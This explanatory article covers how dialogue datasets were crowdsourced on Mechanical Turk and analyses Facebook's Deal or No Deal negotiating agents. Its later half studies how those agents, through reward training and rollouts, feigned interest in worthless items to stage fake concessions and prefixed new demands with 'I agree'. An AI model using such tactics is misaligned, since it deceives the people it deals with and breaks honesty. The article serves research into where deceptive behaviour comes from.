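# Training dialogue models on Mechanical Turk conversations: data quality, coverage and what the models inherit

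## How conversations were collected on Mechanical Turk and turned into training data

A dialogue model is a program that takes in the conversation so far and produces the next message. From the mid-2010s, many research groups collected training conversations by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to chat, bargain, ask one another for donations or book hotels. They saved the transcripts and adjusted a model until it predicted well what those people had said next.

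Some of the resulting models used manipulative tactics that people also use on one another, and often resent. Such tactics work by creating a false impression or playing on feelings, instead of giving true and relevant reasons. In feigned interest, for example, a negotiator pretends to want something worthless to them so that giving it up later looks like a concession. A model that does this may have copied it from the transcripts, or may have learned it during further training that rewarded good results. If the reward keeps producing the tactic, cleaning the transcripts will not remove it. To tell the two origins apart, one needs to know who wrote the conversations, under what conditions, and how they are used in training.

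### The marketplace

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026, the date given in the company notice quoted in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a person hidden inside. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because when a program reached a step it could not do, it would send that step to a person.

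*Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (Hitlin, 2016), a Pew Research Center report, describes how Mechanical Turk worked. A requester (a company, a university group or a single person) posted a task with instructions, a price and conditions on who could take it. Workers took tasks first come, first served. The requester then accepted or rejected the work, and paid Amazon a commission on top of the worker's reward. Most tasks were tiny. In one week of December 2015, 61% of the task groups that Hitlin examined paid ten cents or less, and the most common job was transcribing an image, often of a sales receipt. Only 11% paid more than a dollar, so a twenty-minute conversation for two dollars was unusual.

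Requesters filtered workers mainly by location and by approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. Academics limited 39% of their task groups to people in the United States, while businesses limited 16% of theirs. Researchers collecting conversations used both filters. The bargaining study *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used only US workers with a 95% approval rating and at least 5,000 earlier tasks. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), another bargaining study, required a 95% approval rating and 500 approved tasks.

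Workers compared notes on requesters in forums, and *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a toolkit for building dialogue tasks, warns that a poor reputation drove the better workers away. Researchers therefore had a reason to reject work sparingly. In *Talking to myself*, Fainberg, Krause and colleagues (2018) worried that wrongful rejections would bring bad reviews and slow down their later tasks. They rejected 145 conversations while building a collection of 24,283, about 0.6%. With so few rejections, quality control in such a collection depended mostly on the filters for who could take the task.

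### A live task, step by step

The standard task page did not connect workers to each other, so researchers who wanted a live chat had to run it on their own server. *ParlAI* (2017) describes a software platform that did this. Workers and programs sent and received messages through the same interface, so a researcher could replace a person with a model without rewriting the task. *Mephisto* (Urbanek and Ringshia, 2023) presents a successor, which treats a dialogue as one assignment split into two units that two workers must take on at the same time. The software also offers a training round for newcomers, a test task before any real work, and items with known answers mixed in as a check.

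Urbanek and Ringshia also looked at 35 of the most cited data sets in machine learning. The researchers who built them described how they used paid workers in 31 cases but published the code that ran the collection in only three, so outsiders can seldom see exactly what the workers saw.

*CaSiNo* is better documented than most datasets. Workers first answered questions about their age, gender, ethnicity and education, and took two personality tests. They then watched a video about two art collectors negotiating, with advice to open with high offers, discuss preferences, show emotion where appropriate and back up demands with personal needs. Next, they read the scenario, in which two neighbours at a campsite divide three extra packages each of food, water and firewood. The software randomly ranked the three goods by priority for each worker, who then wrote down reasons to fit the ranking,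 such as a long hike that called for more water.

The software then paired two workers at random. They took turns writing, exchanging at least ten messages, until one entered a deal and the other accepted it, rejected it or walked away. A high-priority package was worth 5 points, a medium one 4 and a low one 3, so a worker who got every package would have scored 36. Chawla and colleagues paid each worker $2 for the task plus a bonus of 8.33 cents a point, up to about $3. If either worker walked away, both received the bonus for five points. An exit survey asked workers how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their partner.

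As a last step, Chawla and colleagues removed conversations that broke off in the middle, had very short messages, or involved workers who wrongly answered check questions about their own priorities. They searched for words such as "mturk" and "amazon" to find people chatting about the task, and used a list of swear words to remove abuse. After a month of collecting, they had 1,030 conversations by 846 people.

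Several of these steps affect what a model can learn. The video taught tactics before the conversations began, and instructions in general change what people say. The cleaning removed the rudest and laziest exchanges. The stakes were real but small, with a high-priority package worth about 42 cents.

### Two workers, a hidden wizard, or one worker alone

Pairing two workers in opposing roles, as in *CaSiNo*, produces genuine persuasion and misunderstanding, because each worker knows something the other does not and wants something from the other. The drawback is that workers have to wait for each other. Fainberg and colleagues tried the method with 618 conversations about films, sport and fashion, and found that workers took 37 seconds on average to reply. The median worker needed 14.9 minutes, and only about half of the tasks were completed. When one worker left, the researchers asked the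 other to imagine the rest of the conversation and type both sides. In the end, 32% of the conversations were incomplete and another 35% had a part in which one worker wrote both sides, so two people talked from start to finish in about a third.

In Wizard-of-Oz collection, one person plays a computer system and the other plays its user, who often believes the system is real. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) used this method for errands such as ordering pizza or booking a car repair. Mechanical Turk workers spoke their requests aloud and earned $1.00 to $1.30 for a session of five to seven minutes. The "assistant" was a hired analyst with two hours of training, who typed replies that a synthetic voice read out. The method yields speech close to what people would say to a capable machine, including hesitations and changes of mind, but it is slow and expensive because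 someone has to train the analysts and transcribe the recordings.

Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016) used a cheaper method in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*. Each worker read the conversation so far and added a single turn as either user or wizard, so nobody had to wait for a partner to reply. The wizard also filled in a form recording what the user had asked for, and these forms served as labels for training the model. The researchers collected about 680 restaurant conversations, some of them unfinished, in about three days for roughly $400. *CRWIZ* (2020) kept the conversation live but gave the wizard a menu of ready-made replies, so untrained workers could play the role.

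Wizard-of-Oz data is limited for studying manipulation because the wizard's job is to help the user, and the wizard gains nothing by talking the user into anything. Where each worker adds only one turn, no worker can set up a manoeuvre early in the conversation and carry it through later.

Some researchers collected self-dialogues, in which one worker writes both sides of the conversation. Fainberg and colleagues gave workers a topic and, for most tasks, twenty empty text boxes, and paid 70 to 80 cents for a conversation of ten turns a side. They gathered 3.65 million words on 23 topics from 2,717 workers for use in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition. The median task took 6.5 minutes, and the cost was half that of paying two people. Byrne and colleagues collected 7,708 self-dialogues alongside their spoken sessions, each for about a sixth of the price of a spoken conversation.

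Both groups were pleased with the quality of the self-dialogues. Fainberg and colleagues judged them more coherent and engaging than the two-person chats, though they based this on their own reading and report no blind ratings. Byrne and colleagues compared 5,000 self-dialogues with 5,000 spoken conversations by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The self-dialogues scored 16.3 and the spoken conversations 6.4, and Byrne and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the self-dialogues were more varied. Part of the gap may be due to the small staff of analysts who supplied one side of every spoken conversation.

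One worker writes both sides of a self-dialogue. In one published sample, a speaker who finds the singer Ed Sheeran overrated hears a few song titles and ends by asking to borrow the CD. In a sample from the two-person chats, fans of two football teams argue over which has won more championships. They misunderstand each other for a dozen messages, until one tells the other to check Google and they find that they were counting different things. Fainberg and colleagues treated such corrections as a defect, which is reasonable if the goal is a pleasant chatbot. But a worker who writes both sides cannot deceive the partner or misjudge what the partner wants, so persuasion in self-dialogues reflects how one person imagines it.

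### Who the workers were

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers but published nothing about who they were. To find out, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

To estimate the whole population they borrowed a method that ecologists use on animals. Catch n₁ animals, mark them and let them go; later catch n₂ and count the m that carry a mark. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the population is

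N = n₁ · n₂ / m

In April 2015, 2,812 workers took the survey, in June 2,828 did, and 593 took it both times, which gives an estimate of 13,410 workers in total. That estimate is far too low because some workers are more likely to take part than others. People who are on the site every day tend to turn up in both samples, which increases the overlap. If a is a worker's propensity to take part, the expected overlap grows by a factor of 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², and the estimate shrinks accordingly. Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution of propensities to the number of times each person had appeared. It implied that about 78% of all workers had never taken the survey, which puts the total near 179,000. A more cautious method gave a lower bound of about 98,000. Multiplying 179,000 by the average propensity gives about 2,450 workers available at any moment. Half of the workers left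 within about 400 days, and newcomers replaced them.

About 75% of respondents were in the United States and 16% in India. Indian workers were more willing to take the survey than others, and after correcting for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated their share of workers at 10 to 14%. Women made up 51% of all respondents and 55% of US respondents. Sixty per cent were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans. The median household income of US workers was about $47,000, roughly $10,000 below the national median.

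Hitlin asked about education and race as well, in a survey of 3,370 US workers in February 2016.

| | US workers on Mechanical Turk | All working US adults |
|---|---|---|
| College degree or more | 51% | 36% |
| High school or less | 12% | 35% |
| Under 50 | 88% | 66% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 77% | 65% |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 6% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 16% |

Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not be accurate for workers on the site who don't answer surveys. The *CaSiNo* participants were similar to the respondents, however. Their mean age was 37, about three-quarters were white Americans, and the most common level of education was a four-year degree.

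The conversations in these data sets therefore came largely from white Americans under 50, who had more schooling and less money than the average worker. Filtering for US workers excluded workers in India, who made up a tenth of the marketplace. Requiring thousands of approved tasks favoured regulars whose work had satisfied requesters. They may well be more careful and compliant than other people, though none of these studies measured that.

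They were also doing the work for pay. Just over half of the people Hitlin surveyed reported earning less than $5 an hour, and a quarter got most or all of their income from the site. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes starting there in 2015 after a life-altering illness, among single parents, carers and disabled people who needed to work from home. Someone paid by the conversation earns more per hour by finishing quickly, so when two strangers in a transcript agree after a few short messages, the pay may explain it as well as their temperament does. TechRadar notes that by 2023 some workers were using AI systems to do their tasks, which makes it less certain that people wrote the later transcripts.

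### From transcript to training example

Lewis and colleagues had workers divide books, hats and balls, and turned each conversation into two training examples, one from each speaker's point of view. An example begins with the speaker's goal, written as six numbers that give the count of each item and the value of one such item to that speaker. For one book worth 3 points, one hat worth 1 and three balls worth 2 each, the goal reads 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 2. The words of the conversation follow, with markers that separate the messages the speaker wrote from those the speaker received. The example ends with the agreed division. The partner's example has the same words, but the markers are swapped and the goal is different. If the partner valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0, that goal would read 1, 6, 1, 4, 3, 0.

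Because each example includes the goal, the same sentence can mean different things. "I'd like the balls" is a plain statement when the first speaker says it but a false signal when the second does.

Imitation training, also called supervised or likelihood training, adjusts the model so that the words in the transcripts become as probable as possible. It minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

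where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, xₜ for the word at position t and g for the speaker's goal. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6. (Lewis and colleagues add a second term of the same form for predicting the final division.)

Minimizing the loss pushes the model towards making each choice as often as the workers did. Suppose that in some situation workers demanded everything nine times in ten and offered a split once in ten. If the model gives the demand probability p and the split probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9.

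Real models don't exactly match the word frequencies in their training data, and the way researchers sample replies can widen the gap. Setting the sampling temperature below 1 makes likely words even likelier. Lewis and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then have probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. As a result, a habit shared by nine in ten workers appears in the model's replies almost every time, even without reward-based training.

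Reward training has another aim. It maximises the expected score,

J(θ) = E[r]

where r is the score at the end of a conversation and E is the average over the conversations that the model would have. The method is reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues began with a model already trained by imitation and let it bargain with a simulated partner, a fixed copy of that same model. After each conversation they changed θ in the direction of

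Σₜ γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ) ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

summing over the words that the learning model had produced. Here μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, and γ, set at 0.95, gives the last words the most weight. When the score beats the average, every word that the model used becomes likelier; when it falls short, every word becomes less likely. After every four such steps the researchers added one step of imitation training, to stop the model from drifting away from English.

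The score doesn't measure honesty or similarity to what a worker would have said. Lewis and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate the people in their data, who were generally honest, should give a deceptive message a low probability, even though the message may earn a high score.

In reward training, though, the model can learn only from messages it happens to try, and at first those come from its imitation of the workers. The training may turn a rare human habit into a common one. It may also teach the model to use the workers' ordinary sentences for a new tactic, such as saying "I'd like the balls" when its goal gives the balls little value.

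### Telling copying from discovery

Whether a model inherited a tactic from the workers or learned it from reward training can be tested by comparing how often the tactic occurs in the workers' conversations, in those of a model trained only by imitation, and in those of a model also trained for reward. If the three rates are about equal, the model inherited the tactic. If the rate is low for the workers and the imitation model but jumps after reward training, the reward is responsible. If the rate is already higher in the imitation model than among the workers, that suggests amplification, and the sampling temperature is the first thing to check.

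If a tactic appears only after reward training, that is the best evidence that the model discovered it, but its absence from the workers' conversations doesn't prove that workers never use it. If a tactic occurs in none of 1,030 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n. Reward training could have made a tactic that workers rarely use more common.

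The comparison is fair only if everything else is the same. Both models should be tested on the scenarios the workers were given, at the same sampling temperature and with the same kind of partner. The kind of partner matters because a trick that works on a simulated partner may fail on a person and then stop appearing in the conversation.

Tactics are hard to count reliably. Three trained annotators labelled 4,615 messages from *CaSiNo* for nine tactics. "Self-need", arguing from one's own needs, appeared in 964 messages, and "undervalue-partner", playing down what the other side needs, in 131. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.89 for appeals to other people's needs but only 0.42 for empathy, which the researchers left out of their analysis. They measured agreement on about 120 messages. At the overall rate, a sample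 of that size would contain three or four cases of undervaluing a partner, so the score of 0.72 for that label is based on very few examples.

Labels of this kind also record what a speaker said, not whether it was true. A *CaSiNo* worker who pleads for firewood to keep the children warm is defending a priority that the software assigned at random, and the reason may or may not come from a real camping trip. Feigned interest is easier to detect when a dataset records speakers' goals as numbers. Researchers can look for speakers who ask for an item worth zero to them and later trade it away, and can apply the same rule to workers and models.

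## Deal or No Deal: a negotiating model that feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory reported in 2017 that their negotiating models sometimes feigned interest in items worth nothing to them, though nobody had programmed them to. The models began with no knowledge of English and learned it entirely from one set of Mechanical Turk transcripts, so the tactic must have come from those transcripts, the pursuit of points, or both.

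### The game

Pairs of workers divided a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. The software gave each worker a private value for each kind of item, and the whole pool was always worth 10 points to each of them. The values were random, except that every item had to be worth something to at least one worker and some items had to be worth something to both, so the two workers could never both score 10. Feigned interest depends on items that are worthless to one worker but valuable to the other, which these rules allowed.

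Workers were told on the task page to try hard to get as many points as possible. Once either worker in a pair marked the deal as done, each separately entered the division they had agreed on, and if the entries conflicted, both scored zero. After ten turns, they could also stop without a deal, again for zero points. Workers earned $0.15 per conversation, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximal score. The bonus raised their pay by a third, but all deals with lower scores paid the same.

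Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations, using only experienced US workers with high approval ratings. The conversations covered 2,236 scenarios, each with one pool of items and two sets of values. They set aside 252 scenarios, with 526 conversations, for testing. The average conversation had 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, or about 50 words, so the whole collection has roughly 290,000 words. The workers agreed on a division 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average. The deals were Pareto optimal 76.9% of the time, meaning that neither side could have gained without the other losing.

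### Four agents

All four agents in the study used the same kind of small recurrent network, which processes a conversation one word at a time and updates a running summary. The agents differed in whether and when they tried to score points.

- The imitation agent (LIKELIHOOD in the paper) samples a reply from the model of what workers said.
- The reward-trained agent (RL) samples in the same way, but from a model that has also gone through reward training.
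- The rollout agent (ROLLOUTS) keeps the imitation model as it is. Before each message it samples several replies, simulates how the conversation might continue after each one and sends the reply with the best expected score.
- The full agent (RL+ROLLOUTS) chooses its messages in the same way but uses the reward-trained model.

The reward training used 4,086 simulated conversations. When the researchers let both partners learn at once, the language became garbled, so they kept the practice partner fixed. Lewis's slides for a talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, include output such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Reynolds (2017) reported in the New Scientist article *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* that a bot trained only to maximise its score negotiated much better than the imitation bot, but that people couldn't understand it.

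### Choosing a message by simulating the rest of the conversation

A rollout works because the network has learned to predict both speakers' words. Given a conversation and a possible next message, it can write the partner's answer, its own answer to that, and so on to the end. Lewis and colleagues set the procedure up as follows:

1. The model samples 10 candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it simulates 5 complete endings.
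3. For each ending, it predicts the final division and works out its own points from that division.
4. It multiplies those points by the probability it gives to the division, because both sides score zero if their entries conflict.
5. It averages the 5 results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the value of a candidate message u is

R(u) = E[ r(o) · p(o | x) ]

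where x is a simulated conversation that continues from u, o is the division at its end, r(o) is the agent's points for that division and E is the average over simulated endings.

An invented example shows how this procedure can favour feigned interest. Suppose the pool holds two books, two hats and a ball. To the agent the books are worth 0, the hats 4 each and the ball 2. The partner has just offered the agent one hat and nothing else. Three of the ten candidates, with invented scores, might look like this:

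| Candidate message | Points counted in five simulated endings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the one hat | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Ask for both hats | 8, 8, 8, 4, 4 | 6.4 |
| Ask for both hats and both books | 10, 10, 8, 8, 2 | 7.6 |

Asking for the hats alone usually succeeds, though in two endings the partner keeps one. Asking for the books as well gives the agent something to trade. In two endings the simulated partner trades the ball for the books, so the agent gets everything it values. In two others the agent gives up the books and keeps the hats, for 8 points. In the last ending, the most likely division is worth 8 points, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.25, so it counts as 2. The agent therefore asks for the books too.

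The quality of the choice depends on how closely the simulated partner matches a real person. If a real person walked away in the two conversations where the simulated partner gave up the ball, the scores would be 0, 0, 8, 8 and 2. The average would fall to 3.6, and the honest request for the hats would be the better move.

The procedure doesn't store a plan to give the books up later. At the next turn, the agent samples ten new candidates and starts again. It also keeps no separate record of what the partner believes. The simulation predicts words and points, and a misleading message can be chosen simply because conversations that begin with it tend to end with high scores.

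### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues tested the agents on held-out scenarios, with Mechanical Turk workers as partners. The researchers told the workers they were chatting with other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't.

| Agent | Agent's score vs worker's, all conversations | Agent's score vs worker's, deals only | Agreed | Pareto optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
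| Reward-trained | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollout | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Full | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The imitation agent gave too much away. When it reached a deal, the worker scored 1.4 points more than it did on average. Lewis said it "agrees too easily", and *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) describes a similar imitation model, trained on the same data, as "quick to concede".

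Part of the imitation agent's softness may come from how it samples its messages and not from the workers. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that at some point in a negotiation workers accept 40% of the time, always by writing "deal", and make a counter-offer 60% of the time, spread evenly over twelve wordings of 5% each. "Deal" is then the most likely single message, even though most workers keep bargaining. If the agents' sampling temperature of 0.5 squared the probabilities of whole messages, "deal" would have a weight of 0.16 and the twelve counter-offers together only 0.03, so the model would accept 84% of the time. The real model samples word by word, so the effect is less exact, but it still favours agreement.

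The full agent had the opposite fault. It was the only agent to outscore its human partners, and it averaged 8.0 points in completed deals. But 43% of its conversations ended without an agreement and scored zero. Across all conversations, it averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation agent, and its partners averaged 4.2. Two workers bargaining with each other had averaged 6.0 each. The rollout agent had the highest average of the four agents across all conversations, at 5.2 points.

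The full agent did far better against the imitation agent, outscoring it 8.3 to 4.2 and reaching a deal 94.4% of the time. The imitation agent usually gave in when pressed, but people often preferred zero points to giving in to a partner who wouldn't move. People's conversations with the full agent averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for those with the imitation agent, and Lewis and colleagues found that the agents pursuing points tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. In a conversation on one of Lewis's slides, the sentence "I will take the balls and hat" appears four times, and the exasperated partner asks whether the other side is reading the messages. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) later retrained negotiators on the same data to study this failure to compromise.

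### A concession that cost nothing

Lewis and colleagues illustrate deception with a conversation in which the full agent and a worker had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. The hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 point to the worker, and the ball and each hat were worth 2.

The agent opened with "You can have the ball if i can have everything else." This division would have given the agent 10 points and the worker 2. The demand included four books that were worth no points to the agent.

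The worker refused, writing that "the ball is not going to give me anything". This was also false, because the ball was worth 2 points out of 10 to the worker, who may have thought that too little to matter.

The agent replied, "I need the hats and you can have the rest". The worker accepted, and the agent wrote, "Great! Thank you!" The agent got its 10 points and the worker got 6.

The new offer was worth three times as much as the old one to the worker, but exactly the same to the agent. A worker who can't see the agent's values has good reason to read the change as a sacrifice, and people who receive a concession often feel they should make one too. Here the worker could have asked for one of the hats. If they had split the hats and the worker had taken everything else, the worker would have scored 8 points and the agent 5.

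It's hard to say how much the opening demand contributed, since the worker might have accepted the final offer if it had come first. In another conversation in the paper, the full agent got the same result, 10 points to 6, by sticking to its original demand, without asking for any items that were worthless to it. There was one book, worth 6 points to the agent, one hat, worth 4, and three balls, worth nothing. The agent offered the balls in exchange for the book and the hat. The worker refused and demanded the book. The agent repeated its demand, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", and the worker agreed after checking that all three balls were part of the bargain.

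"Everything else" is also a weak expression of interest in books. A clearer case appears on a slide that Lewis headed "apparently deliberately deceptive". Two kinds of item were worth nothing, and the third was worth 10 points. If the slide follows the game's usual order of books, hats and balls, only the ball had any value. One speaker opens with "I would need the book and 3 hats". The other asks for the ball and two hats. The first replies, "That would work for me. I can take the ball and 1 hat." This speaker has claimed to need the worthless items, then asked for the only valuable one as if making a concession.

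At least one of the agent's concessions was real. In a third conversation in the paper, it asked for three books and three hats, then settled for the hats and a ball. The books were worth 1 point each to it, so it ended with 7 points instead of the 9 its first request would have earned. Such a conversation reads much like the deceptive one, and only the agent's private values for the items distinguish the two.

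### Why the tactic works on people

Psychologists had studied the tactic long before. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, without necessarily knowing it. A negotiator can pretend to want the opposite, then concede it in exchange for something else. People in their laboratory simulation used such misrepresentation in 28% of negotiations, and it led to favourable outcomes. They used it more when they cared mainly about their own results, and less when both sides had recognised their shared interest. Some lied about what they wanted, while others kept quiet when their partner offered them, as a favour, the outcome they already preferred.

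A player in the Facebook game can exploit a worthless item in the same way. If the books are worth nothing to one player and something to the other, both do best when the books go to the player who values them. But the player who doesn't value them can pretend to, and ask for something in return for giving them up.

The year before the Facebook study, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how much a negotiator can gain from such a lie. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She wants only apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, a fair split gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets $20 worth. If she says that she likes all the fruit equally, a fair split appears to be three pieces each. She takes the three apples, worth $30 to her, and he takes the oranges,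 worth $15 to him, believing that she also got $15 worth.

The lie relies on people's tendency to look for an even split and to expect others to be honest about their needs. People also tend to assume, mistakenly, that the other side wants exactly what they want, so a false claim to want the same things sounds natural. For a class of games with five issues, Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of the two sides' rankings and found none in which lying hurt the liar. That result assumes that the liar knows the partner's preferences and that the partner believes the lie. In a separate experiment, people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one.

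Feigning interest in worthless items therefore works because of how the game is structured. A program searching for high scores could find the tactic for the same reason people do, and workers could also have used it in the transcribed conversations.

### Evidence that the pursuit of points produced it

Lewis and colleagues attribute the feigned interest to the pursuit of points. They write that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals". Their remark that the workers were "generally honest" supports this view. Facebook likewise said in its announcement of the research that the behaviour "was discovered by the bot".

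The scoring makes this plausible. An agent loses no points by asking for books it doesn't want and later giving them up. The only risk is that the partner will walk out, and the imitation model used as its practice partner seldom failed to reach a deal. Against such a partner, extra demands carry little risk and sometimes give the agent something to concede later.

Pursuing points also appears to have changed which messages the agents ranked highly. The researchers measured how each agent ranked the messages workers had actually written among the 2,083 different messages in the test conversations. The average rank was 522 for the imitation agent and 518 for the reward-trained one, so reward training alone made hardly any difference on this measure. It was 844 for the rollout agent and 860 for the full agent. Choosing messages by simulated score moved the agents away from what a worker would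 have said, even though the rollout agent's candidates all still came from the imitation model.

However, these statements about the tactic's origin do not rule out that the agents copied it from the workers. A model can learn a habit from its training data without anyone programming it. "Generally honest" describes the workers as a group, without a figure. That description would still be compatible with the tactic occurring in a few per cent of conversations, which would give the agents hundreds of examples.

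### Evidence that the workers supplied it

In the same passage of its announcement, Facebook called feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly". If so, some of the people on Mechanical Turk presumably used it. The news site Quartz, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie*, reported that the company wasn't sure whether the system had learned the tactic from the human negotiators or stumbled on it.

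The rollout procedure also limits how far an agent can go beyond its data. The rollout agent can send a message only if the imitation model proposes it. If the imitation model produces some kind of message with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten independent candidates is of that kind is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which is never more than 10p. A move that the imitation model would make in 1 turn out of 100 can therefore appear in at most about 9.6% of the rollout agent's turns in the same situation, and one that it would make in 1 turn out of 1,000 in at most about 1%. Selection can amplify a tactic roughly tenfold, but it can't produce a message that the imitation model never suggests. The full agent has more freedom because reward training has already changed the probabilities. Both printed conversations that Lewis and colleagues discuss as hard bargaining or deception come from that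 agent, so the tenfold limit doesn't settle their case.

When the imitation agent talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages matched messages in the training data word for word. This is strong evidence of where the sentences came from but weaker evidence of where the tactic came from, since an agent can mislead its partner using only sentences that workers wrote sincerely.

The transcripts are more informative because they record both players' values. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which accompanies a copy of the data, prints one human conversation as a sample, and it seems to contain feigned interest. Two workers are dividing three books, a hat and two balls. The hat is worth 8 points to one worker, the balls 1 each and the books nothing. That worker opens with "i love basketball and reading". The partner wants the hat and the balls. After a little haggling,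 the first worker offers to take only the hat and gets it, for 8 points. The partner gets the books and the balls, which are worth 7 points to the partner.

Other examples are easy to find in the copy that Hugging Face hosts. One worker, who valued the book at 10 points and everything else at nothing, asked for "book and two balls". The partner offered the book and one ball. The worker accepted, giving up a ball worth nothing to them, and scored 10. Another worker, who valued a hat at 8 points, a book at 1 and balls at nothing, asked for one of each. The partner offered the hat and a book instead, calling this "fair points", and the worker accepted and scored 9.

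The tactic sometimes failed when people used it too. One worker, for whom the book was again worth all 10 points, began by asking for the book and the hat. The partner valued the book at 6 points and wouldn't give it up. The worker then offered to let the partner have everything except the book, but they still didn't reach a deal.

Some workers told plainer lies. In one conversation, a worker had a hat worth 7 points and a ball worth 3, but told the partner each was worth only 1. When the partner conceded the hat, the worker complained that it would bring only 1 point and begged for a book as well, "to get two points please", though the book was worth nothing to this worker. The partner gave in, but the two entered different divisions and neither scored. Elsewhere, a worker turned down a division worth 7 points, saying it would leave "only few points", and ended up with all 10. Another mentioned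 a younger brother's birthday to argue for a share of the balls.

Many workers were frank. In one exchange, a worker volunteered that books had no value to them, the partner replied that hats had no value to them, and each finished with 7 points. The collection may well be "generally honest", but the imitation model also trained on the liars' messages. Each training example included the speaker's true values, so the model had direct examples of people asking for things that were worth nothing to them.

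Even these examples are ambiguous. A worker who asks for "book and two balls" may be planning to trade the balls away, but may also think that asking for three things sounds normal, or may have misread the values. The page also encouraged some pretence. One worker who was happy with an offer told the partner that they would "pretend to disagree" to avoid a system warning. The partner cheerfully disagreed back, and then they made the deal. An imitation model cannot distinguish this haggling from the real kind.

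The agents' tactic may also have started as an error. A small network may not always connect its words to its values correctly. If it asked for worthless books by mistake and then gave them up as soon as the partner objected, the conversation would look like feigned interest. Training for points wouldn't remove such mistakes, because they don't lower the score, and it would reinforce them whenever the partner gave something in return.

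### "I agree", followed by a counter-offer

The full agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed different terms, which human partners found frustrating. This odd habit shows how an agent can combine human phrases with the pursuit of points.

According to Lewis and colleagues, messages that begin with "I agree" often come at the end of the workers' conversations, and the partner rarely keeps bargaining afterwards. This is probably because the two have already agreed. The model learns only that the words tend to come before the end of the bargaining. When it simulates the reply to "I agree" plus a new demand, the simulated partner tends to stop arguing, and the demand goes through. The message therefore gets a high score, and the agent sends it.

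The "Ok" before the repeated demand for the book and the hat looks like a mild form of the same behavior, as does "That would work for me" in the conversation on Lewis's slide.

The workers' influence is easier to separate from the effect of training for points here than with feigned interest. The model learned "I agree" from workers, who used it at the end of conversations. Training it to score points then led it to use the phrase where it no longer meant agreement. The researchers offer this explanation but didn't test it separately. It accounts for why the habit persisted even though it annoyed people. The simulated partner had learned from conversations in which "I agree" was sincere, while a person who reads the whole message sees the contradiction at once.

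Feigned interest may have developed in a similar way. The workers may have supplied both the requests and the habit of responding to a concession, while the scoring favored requests the agent could drop without losing points. The main difference is that workers also feigned interest themselves, at least occasionally, so the model could have copied the tactic directly, an explanation that mostly doesn't fit the misplaced "I agree".

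### No one has published the count that would decide it

No one appears to have published a count of feigned interest in the workers' conversations or the imitation-only agent's. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" among their models but give no rate for any of the four agents. Later work on the game doesn't supply these counts either. For instance, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scored deception in the game, but only in conversations between language models.

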